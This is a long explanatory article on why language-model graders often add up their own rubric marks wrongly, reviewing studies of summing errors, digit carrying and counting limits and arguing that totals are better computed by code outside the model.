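# Why language models add up their own marks unreliably, and why totals should be computed outside the model

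## How does a language model arrive at a total when it marks work?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and it can then answer questions, summarise documents, write software and mark work. Universities have tried language models on exam scripts and essays, and AI developers use them to mark the answers of other models. In both cases the model works from a list of criteria, each with points to award or deduct, and the marks for the criteria usually have to be combined into one number.

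Many systems also have the model add up the marks. The model does not add the way a calculator or a spreadsheet does, even when the sum is only five or ten small numbers and looks like the easiest part of the job. Whether the model should do the adding is a separate question from whether adding is the right way to combine the marks, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Text, one token at a time

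Language models handle text as tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a help page from the company that makes ChatGPT, describes a token as a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and puts 100 tokens of English at roughly 75 words. A model produces its output one token after another. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, set out the mathematics. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has on the order of 10,000 entries. A decoding procedure then picks one, by a fixed rule or by a random draw, and appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a passage of L tokens is the product of these single steps:

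P(t₁, …, t_L) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(t_L | t₁, …, t_{L−1})

where the bar means "given".

A language model produces a total the same way it produces any other text, by predicting a likely continuation. Suppose it has written the marks 3, 2, 0, 2 and 1 for five criteria, followed by the word "Total". The marks affect its prediction of the next number because they are part of the text so far, and a good model will put most of the probability on 8. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that the number equals the sum. If the output format puts the total first, the model produces it before its answer contains any marks. Reasoning models, however, generate hidden reasoning tokens before the visible answer, so a total at the top may follow working that the reader never sees.

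The total is still more than a blind guess. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude, Anthropic's language model, adds 36 and 59 without written working. One internal path produces a rough estimate while another, running in parallel, works out the exact last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Claude developed this method through training on text, without anyone programming it, and the method gives right answers but doesn't guarantee them as an ordinary adding routine does.

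Ordinary adding code runs only if something calls it. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes an arrangement in which the model generates a request for a function, and the application around the model runs the code and sends back the result. By default, the model's output determines whether a call happens, though a developer can force one. Claude has a similar feature. Anthropic's documentation page *Code execution tool* lists calculations with large numbers or many steps among the requests for which Claude runs code, and simple arithmetic among those it answers directly. Adding up five marks is simple arithmetic, so a model with access to a calculator may well write the total without using it.

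### What goes into a marked answer

A model grader is a language model that someone has prompted to mark a piece of work, and the list of criteria is its rubric. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested one on 1,752 handwritten scripts from a Belgian entrance examination in mathematics for engineering students. They illustrate the task with a trigonometric equation worth 8 points. The rubric splits those points over five criteria:

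- 2 for applying the double-angle formula
- 2 for factorising
- 1.5 for solving the first of two cases
- 2 for solving the other case
- 0.5 for writing out the full set of solutions

The sample answer omits a negative square root in the case worth 2 points. The model grader returned "false" for that criterion and "true" for the other four, for a total of 2 + 2 + 1.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 6 points.

The mark or yes/no verdict on one criterion is an item mark. The formula that turns item marks into one score is the aggregation rule, and the plainest is the weighted sum:

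S = Σ wᵢxᵢ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here wᵢ is the number of points available for criterion i, and xᵢ is how far the work meets it, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). *What a difference two years make* (2026) describes a physics-exam study in which the model grader reported a percentage for each criterion and the researchers averaged it over ten runs. An average of 0.6 on a criterion worth 2 points contributed 1.2 points. Some systems use other rules, such as taking the lowest mark or capping the sum.

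Schaus and Ronval's totals are student grades, which they compared with human examiners' marks. Elsewhere the total is a benchmark score, which researchers publish to compare AI models. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of models' answers to questions about pancreatic cancer, subtracts penalty points from reward points and divides by the maximum. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI systems that carry out research tasks, also allows negative weights and divides by the sum of the positive ones. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), a rubric with equal weights splits 100 points evenly among the applicable criteria, and a partly met criterion can earn half its share. One response met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored (100/7) × 2.5 = 35.71.

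A total can also serve as a reward in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model produce 16 answers to each prompt. A model grader scored every answer against a rubric of 7 to 20 items, and the researchers used the scores to adjust the model that had written the answers. Nobody is likely to check the totals one by one at the scale of a training run, so a wrong total directly affects the next adjustment.

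### One record, three designs

An invented example shows the ways a system can get its total. A model grader and a human expert use five criteria to mark the same answer to a ten-point question about why ice floats on water.

| Criterion | Points available | Model grader's item mark | Expert's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than liquid water | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Describes the open crystal structure of ice | 2 | 2 | 2 |
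| Gives figures for the two densities | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Connects density with buoyancy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses full sentences throughout | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct sum | 10 | 8 | 7 |

In the simplest design, the prompt contains the rubric and the model outputs only an overall score, such as "7 out of 10". Without a mark for each item, nobody can check the sum or tell whether the model added anything, because the 7 may be a general impression. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and in their version the grader gives one rating from 1 to 10.

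A system can instead have the model write the item marks and the total together. The output might read "3, 2, 0, 2, 1; total 9". The 9 is the declared total, which the model wrote. Code that adds the same five marks gets 8, the recomputed total, so the declared total doesn't match the marks. *TeachGrade* (2026), a method for scoring short answers, works this way. Its model predicts a mark for each step and a total, and the method keeps the predicted total even when the step marks add up to something else.

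With external computation, the model writes only the separate marks, such as "3, 2, 0, 2, 1". Fixed code outside the model then applies the aggregation rule and returns 8. To help the code find the marks reliably, such systems often use structured output, which restricts the model's answer to named fields with permitted values. Schaus and Ronval's system works this way. An earlier example is *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), a test of whether models can combine several language skills in a short text. Yu, Kaur and colleagues found their graders "unreliable at simple arithmetic", so they kept the graders' marks on the separate criteria and added them up with a short Python script.

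### Two errors inside one total

The expert's marks for the ice question add up to 7, which is the reference total. A declared total of 9 is two points too high, and the excess has two sources:

declared total − reference total = (declared total − recomputed total) + (recomputed total − reference total)

9 − 7 = (9 − 8) + (8 − 7) = 1 + 1

The difference between the declared and the recomputed total is the summing error: the model added its own marks wrongly. The difference between the recomputed and the reference total is the marking error: the model gave marks that the expert did not. The recomputed total appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it drops out, and the identity holds whatever the numbers are. With the same five item marks, three possible declared totals look like this:

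| Declared total | Summing error | Marking error | Declared minus reference total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 9 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 7 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If the model declares a total of 7, its two errors cancel out. It awards a point that the expert withheld, then loses a point in the addition, and so matches the expert's total. Anyone who compares only totals will count this as a perfect result. If code did the adding, the score would rise from 7 to 8, away from the expert's. Computing the total externally removes the addition error but not the marking error, so it can make an individual score less accurate. Over many scripts, the gain depends on how large the two errors are and how often they shift the total in opposite directions.

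Marking errors can also cancel each other out. If the model grader had wrongly denied the 2 points for crystal structure and wrongly granted the 2 points for density figures, the recomputed total would not change. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for checking marks criterion by criterion, because agreement on an answer's total can hide disagreement about its parts.

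Teachers can also get totals wrong. *TeachGrade* reports the summing error, which is the declared total minus the sum of the step marks. It finds a nonzero error for 15 answers in the teachers' own labels, compared with 277 to 1,215 answers for the three model methods it compares. If a study uses the teacher's written total as its reference without adding up the teacher's marks again, it will count the teacher's adding mistakes as marking errors by the model.

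### Agreement over many scripts

The identity describes one piece of work. Studies report agreement over hundreds of them, and four measures recur.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's scores and the reference scores, regardless of direction. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) pairs it with the average signed difference, which is positive for a lenient grader and negative for a harsh one. Correlation, usually Pearson's r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance on an ordered scale. To calculate it, divide the average squared difference between the two sets of scores by the average squared difference that random pairing of the same scores would give, then subtract the result from 1. *Agreement Between Large Language Models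 and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, found that kappa was the most common of these measures in its field. Intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work, rather than between graders or repeated runs.

The same grader can score very differently on different measures. Say an expert gives four scripts 3, 5, 6 and 8 points, and a model gives them 5, 7, 8 and 10. The model marks every script two points too high, so the mean absolute error is 2. The correlation is 1, because the scores rise and fall together. Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 4/10.5, or 0.62. Intraclass correlation has two forms. The consistency form ignores a constant offset and gives 1 here, while the absolute-agreement form counts the offset and gives 0.68. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen,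 2019) treats a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value as a sign of systematic error.

Item marks can also be unstable even when the coefficient is respectable. Tonmoy and colleagues ran each of three fine-tuned models five times on the same answers. The intraclass correlations were between 0.79 and 0.87, but 50% to 64% of the criteria received different marks from one run to another.

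None of the four measures separates summing error from marking error, either. A mean absolute error computed on declared totals mixes the two in unknown proportions. Schaus and Ronval report a mean absolute error of 4.7% to 7.1% of the exam scale, which contains only marking error because code did all their adding.

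## How often do models add up their own marks wrongly?

Published counts range from 7 wrong sums in 32 marked answers to none in 60. The two checks used different models, and the second involved much easier sums, so neither figure is a general rate. Researchers can find summing errors without human marks by comparing a model's item marks with its declared total, but many studies lack one of the two or never compare them.

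### Wrong sums without a rate

In the appendix to *SKILL-MIX*, a 2023 test of how well models combine language skills, Yu and colleagues give an early example. It is a grading response, based on a real one, by LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta. The rubric had five criteria worth one point each. The model awarded 4 points but gave the total as 3 out of 5. Yu and colleagues call such cases common but give no figure.

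They could have calculated one from their own outputs. The final version of the prompt still asked LLaMA-2 to finish with a total, which their script ignored. LLaMA-2 did 270 gradings for each of 34 combinations of AI model and difficulty level, producing 9,180 outputs that should each contain five to nine item marks and LLaMA-2's own total.

In *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (2024), researchers asked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, for a single grade on a whole exam problem. The model graded each part anyway. It gave one student 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 points, which add up to 11, but reported a total of 11.5. The researchers concluded that the arithmetic is better left to Python or Excel. Asking for a single grade per problem produced less agreement with the teaching assistants than any other method in the study (R²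 = 0.43), but one half-point error isn't enough to tell how much of the disagreement came from addition.

Other papers mention the problem without measuring it. Schaus and Ronval list "arithmetic summing errors" among the weaknesses of asking a model for a score directly. They cite a 2024 paper by Kortemeyer and colleagues, almost certainly the thermodynamics study, so their claim is based on a real wrong sum but not on a measured rate. Their own system provides no further evidence because its model never writes a total. Neither does the model in *What a difference two years make*, a 2025 physics-exam study that used GPT-4-Turbo. Teams that take summing errors seriously tend to design their systems to prevent them, so the errors are never measured.

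Essay scoring offers a much larger set of totals to check. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, had GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-2-70B each give 1,569 school essays four trait marks and a total. They compared the 3,138 totals with those of human raters. Llama's highest total was 26, on a scale that ends at 15. This could have come from bad addition or from trait marks outside the permitted range, which both models occasionally gave. Adding up the trait marks for that essay would show whether the addition was wrong.

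### Seven slips in 32 answers

The *TeachGrade* counts, 277 to 1,215 mismatched answers depending on the method, show that the problem can be large. A smaller study, *CoTAL* (Cohn, Ashwin and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail about the sums themselves. In it, GPT-4 marked short answers by sixth-graders at a school in the southeastern United States. One task asked pupils to write three rules for what happens when rain falls on a surface that can absorb only a limited amount of water, covering rainfall below, equal to and above that limit. Each rule could earn one point for the condition, one for the amount absorbed and one for the runoff, so the highest possible total was nine.

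The researchers tested GPT-4 on 32 answers. They set its temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, to 0. With a plain prompt for scores only, GPT-4 gave a total exactly one point too low for 7 of the 32 answers because it added its own marks wrongly. In a typical case, it awarded 8 points but gave a total of 7.

Cohn and colleagues also tested their full method, which gives the model marked examples with written reasoning, a list of guidelines and an extra example aimed at its most persistent mistakes. With this method, the same slip occurred in 2 of the 32 answers. The two prompts differ in several ways, so any improvement can't be attributed to the written reasoning alone. The evidence for an improvement is also weak. Even if both remaining slips were among the original seven, only five answers changed, and a sign test on five changes in the same direction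 gives p = 0.06.

With the plain prompt, 17 of the 32 declared totals differed from the human totals. If the seven slips are as Cohn and colleagues describe them, the item marks in those answers add up to the right total, so adding them in code would have reduced the number of wrong totals from 17 to about 10, or from 53% to 31%. The full method also reduced the number to 10, but it required a lengthy redesign of the prompt. Using the full method and adding the marks in code would have left about 8 wrong totals.

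The published counts imply that GPT-4 made more summing errors than these seven. With the plain prompt, it got 13 item marks wrong across the 32 answers. Each item is worth one point, so marking errors can account for at most 13 points of difference between the declared and the human totals. Yet 12 of the wrong totals were off by one point and 5 were off by two or more, which makes at least 22 points:

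12 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 22, and 22 − 13 = 9

At least 9 points of difference must therefore come from addition errors, but the seven slips account for only 7. The same calculation for the full method gives at least 4 points of addition error, and the two reported slips account for 2. Some totals must have been wrong in other ways, such as being too high or more than one point too low.

These errors don't show in the agreement statistics. With the plain prompt, the totals had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.930, which looks excellent, although more than half of them were wrong. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point error on a scale from 0 to 9 barely lowers it, but a teacher who enters that total in a gradebook still records a wrong mark.

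### Longer rubrics and decimal marks

Real exams often have more items, worth different fractions of a point. Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025) used language models to mark the written part of the Brazilian bar exam in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*. The written part consists of a legal essay worth 5 points and four questions worth 1.25 points each, and candidates need 6 of the 10 points to pass. The prompt told the model grader to go through the official points table item by item and then add up the marks.

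For two essays by real candidates, Pires and colleagues print the marks of three model graders, with the rubric condensed to 16 lines for criminal law and 15 for labour law. The lines are worth between 0.10 and 0.90 points. GPT-4o, running at temperature 0, added up both lists wrongly:

| Essay | Human total | Sum of GPT-4o's item marks | Declared total | Summing error | Marking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
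| Criminal law | 5.00 | 4.80 | 4.60 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Labour law | 3.90 | 3.70 | 3.50 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

In both essays, half of the difference between GPT-4o's mark and the human examiner's came from addition errors. Adding up the marks in code would have cut the difference from 0.40 to 0.20 points without changing any of GPT-4o's judgements about the law.

The other two graders, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, and both added up their marks correctly on the two essays. Pires and colleagues chose o1 as the grader for their benchmark, in which four AI models sat 21 exams. They noticed no summing errors by o1, but they say that their manual check was not exhaustive and that their system doesn't check the sums automatically.

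One of the 84 exam results is 5.36, but every mark in the rubrics that the paper prints is a multiple of 0.05, so no sum of those marks can equal 5.36. An addition error could explain the figure, but so could a misprint or an item mark outside the permitted values. On another exam, DeepSeek-R1 produced a similarly odd 0.34 by rescaling a score to fit the maximum. A script that added up the item marks would have shown whether the 5.36 was an addition error.

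Small adding errors matter most near a pass mark. Eight of the 84 results lie between 5.80 and 6.15, where an error of 0.20 could change whether a result reaches the threshold of 6.

### Does the number of combinations matter?

Cohn and colleagues had not seen the one-point slip in their earlier work, and they suspect the rubric's length is the cause. Each added yes-or-no mark doubles the number of possible combinations, so nine marks give 2⁹ = 512. The researchers suggest this exponential growth may cause trouble when the model produces its answer, but they present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

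Another task in the same study offers some support. Pupils had to find five errors in a piece of code, so the rubric had five one-point items and only 2⁵ = 32 combinations. GPT-4 marked 33 test answers with the plain prompt. Ten totals were wrong, but all were too high, so the pattern of totals one point too low did not appear. The 19 points that the model wrongly awarded are enough to explain all ten without any mistake in addition. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 7 in 32 against 0 in 33 only about once in 200 times (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.005). But the tasks differ in more than length. The code task, for example, needed a long program description in the prompt.

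The number of combinations is still unlikely to be the cause. A sum of one-point items depends only on how many of them are 1, so nine items have 512 combinations but only ten possible totals. Each extra item doubles the combinations but adds only one step to the count. The full method produced two addition errors and the plain prompt produced seven, although both had the same 512 combinations. LLaMA-2's wrong total in *SKILL-MIX* came from five items, which have 32 combinations. The 16-line criminal-law rubric allows at least 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, yet o1 and DeepSeek-R1 both added up their marks correctly.

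The length of the list may well matter, since a longer list gives a model more chances to skip a mark or count one twice. Researchers could test this by giving a model ready-made lists of 5, 9 and 16 marks and asking only for the total. This would separate the addition from the marking, which none of these studies does.

### A newer model and easier sums

The contrary result comes from *Towards Automated Lexicography* (Ide, Nohejl and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.5 (April 2026 version) to grade computer-generated definitions of Japanese words. The model gave each word four scores from 0 to 100. Precision is the percentage of the generated definitions that match a sense in a reference dictionary, and recall is the percentage of the reference senses that the generated definitions cover. The other two scores measure how clearly the definitions differ from one another and whether they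 follow the style guidelines.

GPT-5.5 produced a written assessment before giving each numerical score. Because language models can get percentages wrong, Ide and colleagues checked by hand whether each of the 60 scores for 15 words followed from the assessment before it. They found no inconsistencies.

This is good evidence that a recent model can carry a simple count through to a final score, but the sums were very easy. The words in the dataset have 1.68 senses on average, and 60% of them have only one. For a word with a single sense in the reference dictionary, recall can only be 0 or 100. In the example Ide and colleagues print, the model finds that both definitions match the reference, writes 2/2 and gives a score of 100. Adding sixteen marks of different sizes takes many more steps, each of which can go wrong.

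### How much the counts can show

These samples are small, so the true rates could be quite different from the observed ones. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit a count reasonably well. The table gives Wilson intervals where some sums were right and some wrong, and a one-sided 95% limit where all were right or all were wrong.

| Source | Model | What the model had to add or count | Summing errors | 95% interval or limit |
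|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues, plain prompt | GPT-4 | Nine one-point items | 7 of 32 (22%) | 11% to 39% |
| Cohn and colleagues, full method | GPT-4 | Nine one-point items | 2 of 32 (6%) | 2% to 20% |
| Pires and colleagues | GPT-4o | 15 or 16 decimal marks | 2 of 2 | Above 22% |
| Pires and colleagues | o1 | 15 or 16 decimal marks | 0 of 2 | Below 78% |
| Ide and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Percentages of a few definitions | 0 of 60 | Below 5% |

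For GPT-4 with the plain prompt, even the low end of the interval means a wrong sum in about one answer out of nine. The two rows for Cohn and colleagues count only the slips they report, so the true figures for those 32 answers are somewhat higher. GPT-4o added wrongly on both of its essays, which shows that the errors happen on long rubrics but not how often. A model that adds wrongly on only 22% of essays would still get both sums wrong about once in twenty tries. The two correct sums from o1 are also weak evidence, because they would be unsurprising even from a model that usually adds wrongly.

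The 5% limit for GPT-5.5 holds only if the 60 scores are independent. Each word has four scores, and a word with many senses makes several of its four calculations harder. If all four scores for a word were always right or wrong together, the sample would amount to 15 independent checks, and the limit would rise to 18%. In an exam with 1,752 scripts, as in the Belgian study, even a 5% error rate would put a wrong total on about 88 of them.

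The intervals cover only sampling error. A different prompt, another subject or a newer version of the model could change the rate by more than the width of the interval. The results suggest that newer models add more reliably, since the clear failures come from LLaMA-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while o1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.5 made no known errors. But GPT-5.5, the newest of them, also had the easiest sums. In these checks it never had to add fifteen or sixteen decimal marks, the kind of sum that GPT-4o got wrong both times.

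## Why can a model get a short sum wrong?

A model can mishandle the digits of a sum, for instance by writing the first digits of the answer before it has worked out what carries over from the later ones. It can also lose its place in the list and skip a mark or count one twice. Researchers have studied digit errors more closely, but the wrong totals on mark sheets look more like the result of skipped marks.

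### Writing the first digit before the carries

A person who adds on paper starts with the units column, because each column can pass a carry to the column on its left. A language model writes from left to right, so it has to produce the leftmost digit first. How much this matters depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) compared three small open models in *The Lookahead Limitation*. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit per token, so 402 takes them three steps. Llama-3-8B usually puts three digits in one token and writes 402 in one step.

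In 147 + 255 = 402, the hundreds digits add up to 3, but the answer starts with 4 because the units (7 + 5 = 12) carry a 1 to the tens, and the tens (4 + 5 + 1 = 10) carry a 1 to the hundreds. A model that writes the answer digit by digit, starting from the left, has to work out both carries before it writes the first digit.

Baeumel and colleagues used probes to test whether models have information about each digit of a sum before they start writing the answer. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity. The team gave each model 5,000 sums of two three-digit numbers and recorded the activity in every layer just before the model began its answer. They trained probes on 4,500 of the sums to predict each digit of the answer, then tested them on the other 500. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes predicted the hundreds digit with high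 accuracy. For the units digit, accuracy stayed below 0.24 in every layer, compared with about 0.10 for guessing. Accuracy was clearly higher for the tens digit than for the units digit. In Llama-3, the probes could predict all three digits, as expected for a model that writes all three at once.

Baeumel and colleagues concluded that the models look one column ahead and no further. Call the sum of the next column t, and the largest carry that could reach that column c_max. The model's estimate of the carry into the digit it is writing is then one of two values:

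⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + c_max) / 10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the two values agree, the digit is safe. If they differ, the model has to guess. With two numbers c_max is 1, so the values differ only when the next column adds up to exactly 9, as it does in 147 + 255.

Adding more numbers allows larger carries, so the next column is less often enough to determine a digit. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the hundreds digits add up to 6 and the tens digits to 28. The carry from the units could be anything from 0 to 3, which would bring the tens to between 28 and 31. The tens therefore carry either 2 or 3, and the answer starts with 8 or 9. Finding out which requires adding the units. They come to 21, which makes the tens 30 and the total 901. A model that looks no further than the tens would get the first digit wrong half the time.

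Baeumel and colleagues tested the idea on sets of 100 sums of two numbers. When the tens column was enough to settle the carry, Mistral and Gemma got at least 98% of the hundreds digits right. When the tens added up to 9 and the carry depended on the units, they got 71% to 86%. Guessing would give 50%, so some information about the units must reach the first digit. Llama-3 had no trouble with these sums, but with six-digit numbers, which it writes as two tokens, its accuracy also fell sharply when the carry into the first token started two columns away.

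The same paper has results for longer lists of three-digit numbers, with no worked example in the prompt:

| Numbers added | Hundreds digit right, as the one-column rule predicts | Hundreds digit right, Mistral | Units digit right, Mistral | Whole sum right, Mistral | Whole sum right, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 99% |
| 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% | 65% | 96% |
| 4 | 88% | 79% | 64% | 42% | 60% |
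| 5 | 83% | 72% | 49% | 20% | 26% |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | 33% | 6% | 11% |

The rule matches the decline in accuracy on the hundreds digit fairly well, but it can't explain the errors in the units digit. No carry enters the units, so a model needs no lookahead to get that digit right. Yet with four numbers, Mistral got the units digit wrong in 36% of sums and the hundreds digit wrong in only 21%. Something other than carrying went wrong in many of these sums, and the problem got worse as the list grew.

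All three models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they answered without writing out any steps. Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether larger models look further ahead.

### How models learn to add

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on a million sums of four numbers between 0 and 999. They tracked the error rate of each digit during training and found that the models learned the thousands digit first, then worked down to the units. They also trained models to write the answer backwards, starting with the units, so that the carries would be ready when needed. Those models still learned the highest digit first, and they learned more slowly.

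The likely reason is that the first digit of a total is easier to predict from any one number than the units digit is. If one of the four numbers starts with 9, the total is more likely to be large, so that 9 helps predict the first digit of the answer. The units digit of one number doesn't help predict the units digit of the answer, because the other three numbers can turn it into anything. Models learn the easier digits first, and can learn the lower digits only once they can handle the higher ones. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, accuracy on most of the lower digits stayed close to chance even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. Larger models of up to 100 million parameters learned the digits in the same order, and so did an existing language model with a billion.

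In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order. Their single-layer transformer learned the units digit fastest. It added two five-digit numbers rather than four shorter ones, so the order may depend on the task. Both studies are consistent with a short lookahead. In Qiu and colleagues' model, each attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier tokens) covered only three neighbouring digits, too few for a carry that runs through several columns.

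Ordinary language models may not carry digits the way people are taught to in school. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) cites earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that such models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb tied to ranges of input values, and that no part of the network was devoted to passing carries along. The two paths that Anthropic found in Claude, one for the rough size of a sum and one for its last digit, also differ from the method taught in school.

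Satariyan and colleagues showed that a network can learn to carry if the numbers are written in a helpful format. They trained a small model to multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. With the digits run together, it got 1% of the products right. With a space between the digits, its best run got 89%. The spaces gave the model a place to hold each carry. When the researchers copied the internal state at one of these spaces from one problem into another, in up to 84% of cases the model wrote the digit that the copied carry implied.

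The remaining errors were almost always a digit that was one too high or too low. Most of the wrong digits were in the middle of an eight-digit product, where an error of one changes the result by 1,000 or 10,000, so these errors have little in common with totals that are one point too low.

### How small errors build up

Length can cause errors even without carries. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) attribute such errors to attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when a model chooses the next one. In a long run of similar tokens, a few should get nearly all the weight. If the attention weights are slightly off, every token adds a little noise. Once the accumulated noise crosses a threshold, the model writes a wrong token.

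With some further assumptions, this gives a formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c:

a = P( χ²_q < q / (r c²) )

Here χ²_q is the sum of q squared random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The parameter r reflects the noise per token, and q is the number of directions in which an error can push the answer. Raju and Netrapalli write the same formula with a gamma function and estimate r and q from data. With q = 2 it becomes simple:

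a = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²))

Suppose a model with q = 2 gets 99.9% of tasks right at length 10. The formula then gives 82% accuracy at length 20 and 35% at length 40. If every step instead had the same small, independent chance of error, accuracy would still be 99.6% at length 40. A model whose errors build up this way can look perfect on short tasks and fail on tasks a few times longer.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight kinds of task, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with written reasoning on. The formula fitted most of the results well. For plain addition of two long numbers, however, it fitted Flash and DeepSeek-R1 but failed completely for Pro, whose errors followed no regular pattern. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro switched methods depending on the length of the numbers. When they prescribed one method in the prompt,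 the formula fitted all three models.

The formula is only suggestive for mark sheets, because it describes two numbers with many digits, while a mark sheet has many numbers with one or two digits each. If noise builds up in a similar way across a list of marks, a grader that adds five marks perfectly could still be unreliable with sixteen, and a test on short rubrics wouldn't reveal the problem.

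### Do carries explain wrong totals?

Neither carrying nor the order in which the model writes digits can explain the clearest published case, GPT-4's one-point errors in Cohn and colleagues' study. GPT-4 was adding nine marks of 0 or 1, so the sum involved no carrying and the total had only one digit.

Half-points produce carries. In the thermodynamics exam, GPT-4V had to add 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The whole-number parts add up to 9 and the four halves to 2, so the total is 11. A model that ignored the halves at first would begin its answer with 9. GPT-4V wrote 11.5, so it got the part that depends on the carry right and the last digit wrong. Counting five halves instead of four, or reading the 2 as 2.5, would give the same total.

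GPT-4o's two totals on the Brazilian bar exam were both 0.20 too low, and the cause is harder to identify. In each case, the model could have skipped one item worth 0.20 or two worth 0.10 each, but with decimal marks it could also have made a carrying error.

These cases look more like miscounting, which researchers have studied separately. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. They gradually lengthened the strings to look for each model's limit, the length beyond which it was wrong more often than right. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. A model is nearly always right below its limit, but it can still slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was an isolated mistake rather than the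 start of a lasting decline in accuracy.

Nine marks are far below these limits, and recent models can count short, clean lists. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters counted lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly, and the 4-billion-parameter version was right 96% of the time. But in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), seven chat models often miscounted the words in a short bracketed list, and different models failed in different ways. Splitting the words into more tokens didn't make the counting harder, so tokenisation doesn't explain the failures.

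The format of a list strongly affects how well a model counts its items. In Dai and Fan's study, one leading model could count to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 when section signs did. Items mixed in with other material are even harder to count. When Dai and Fan had six open models count one symbol among distractors and answer at once, accuracy was between 10% and 48%, at counts the same models handled easily in a uniform string. This result is more relevant to graders because they rarely write their marks as a clean list.

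Dai and Fan also examined the layers of the six open models. A simple readout could recover the approximate count from the early layers even when the model's answer was wrong, so the later layers lost that information. A grader could therefore give a wrong total even though its early layers had registered nearly every mark.

### Keeping a running sum

Marks usually have different values, so a grader has to keep a running sum rather than a count. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to the total so far. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without written reasoning,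 even the best of the seven models in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn.

Some loss of accuracy is inevitable as a sum gets longer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t. At 99% per step, it gets a sum of sixteen marks right 85% of the time. About 78% of GPT-4's nine-mark sums avoided the one-point slip. A success rate of 97.3% per mark would produce that result, since 0.973⁹ is about 0.78, so a model can handle almost every mark correctly and still get about one total in five wrong.

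Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step falls as the task goes on, so results are worse than this formula suggests. The model's own earlier mistakes are part of the cause. When the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers, the model got the next step wrong more often as that share rose. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. Larger models showed the same effect, but Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

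*WMIP* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested whether models could follow values through a series of updates and then report one of them. Across all the models, accuracy was 85% on single-step arithmetic and 32% on the tracking task. On the tracking task, 52% of answers were right when the requested value had changed once, and 18% were right when it had changed four or more times. The absolute figures are low because some models were weak and some ran out of room to answer, but the gap between one step and several appeared in every model.

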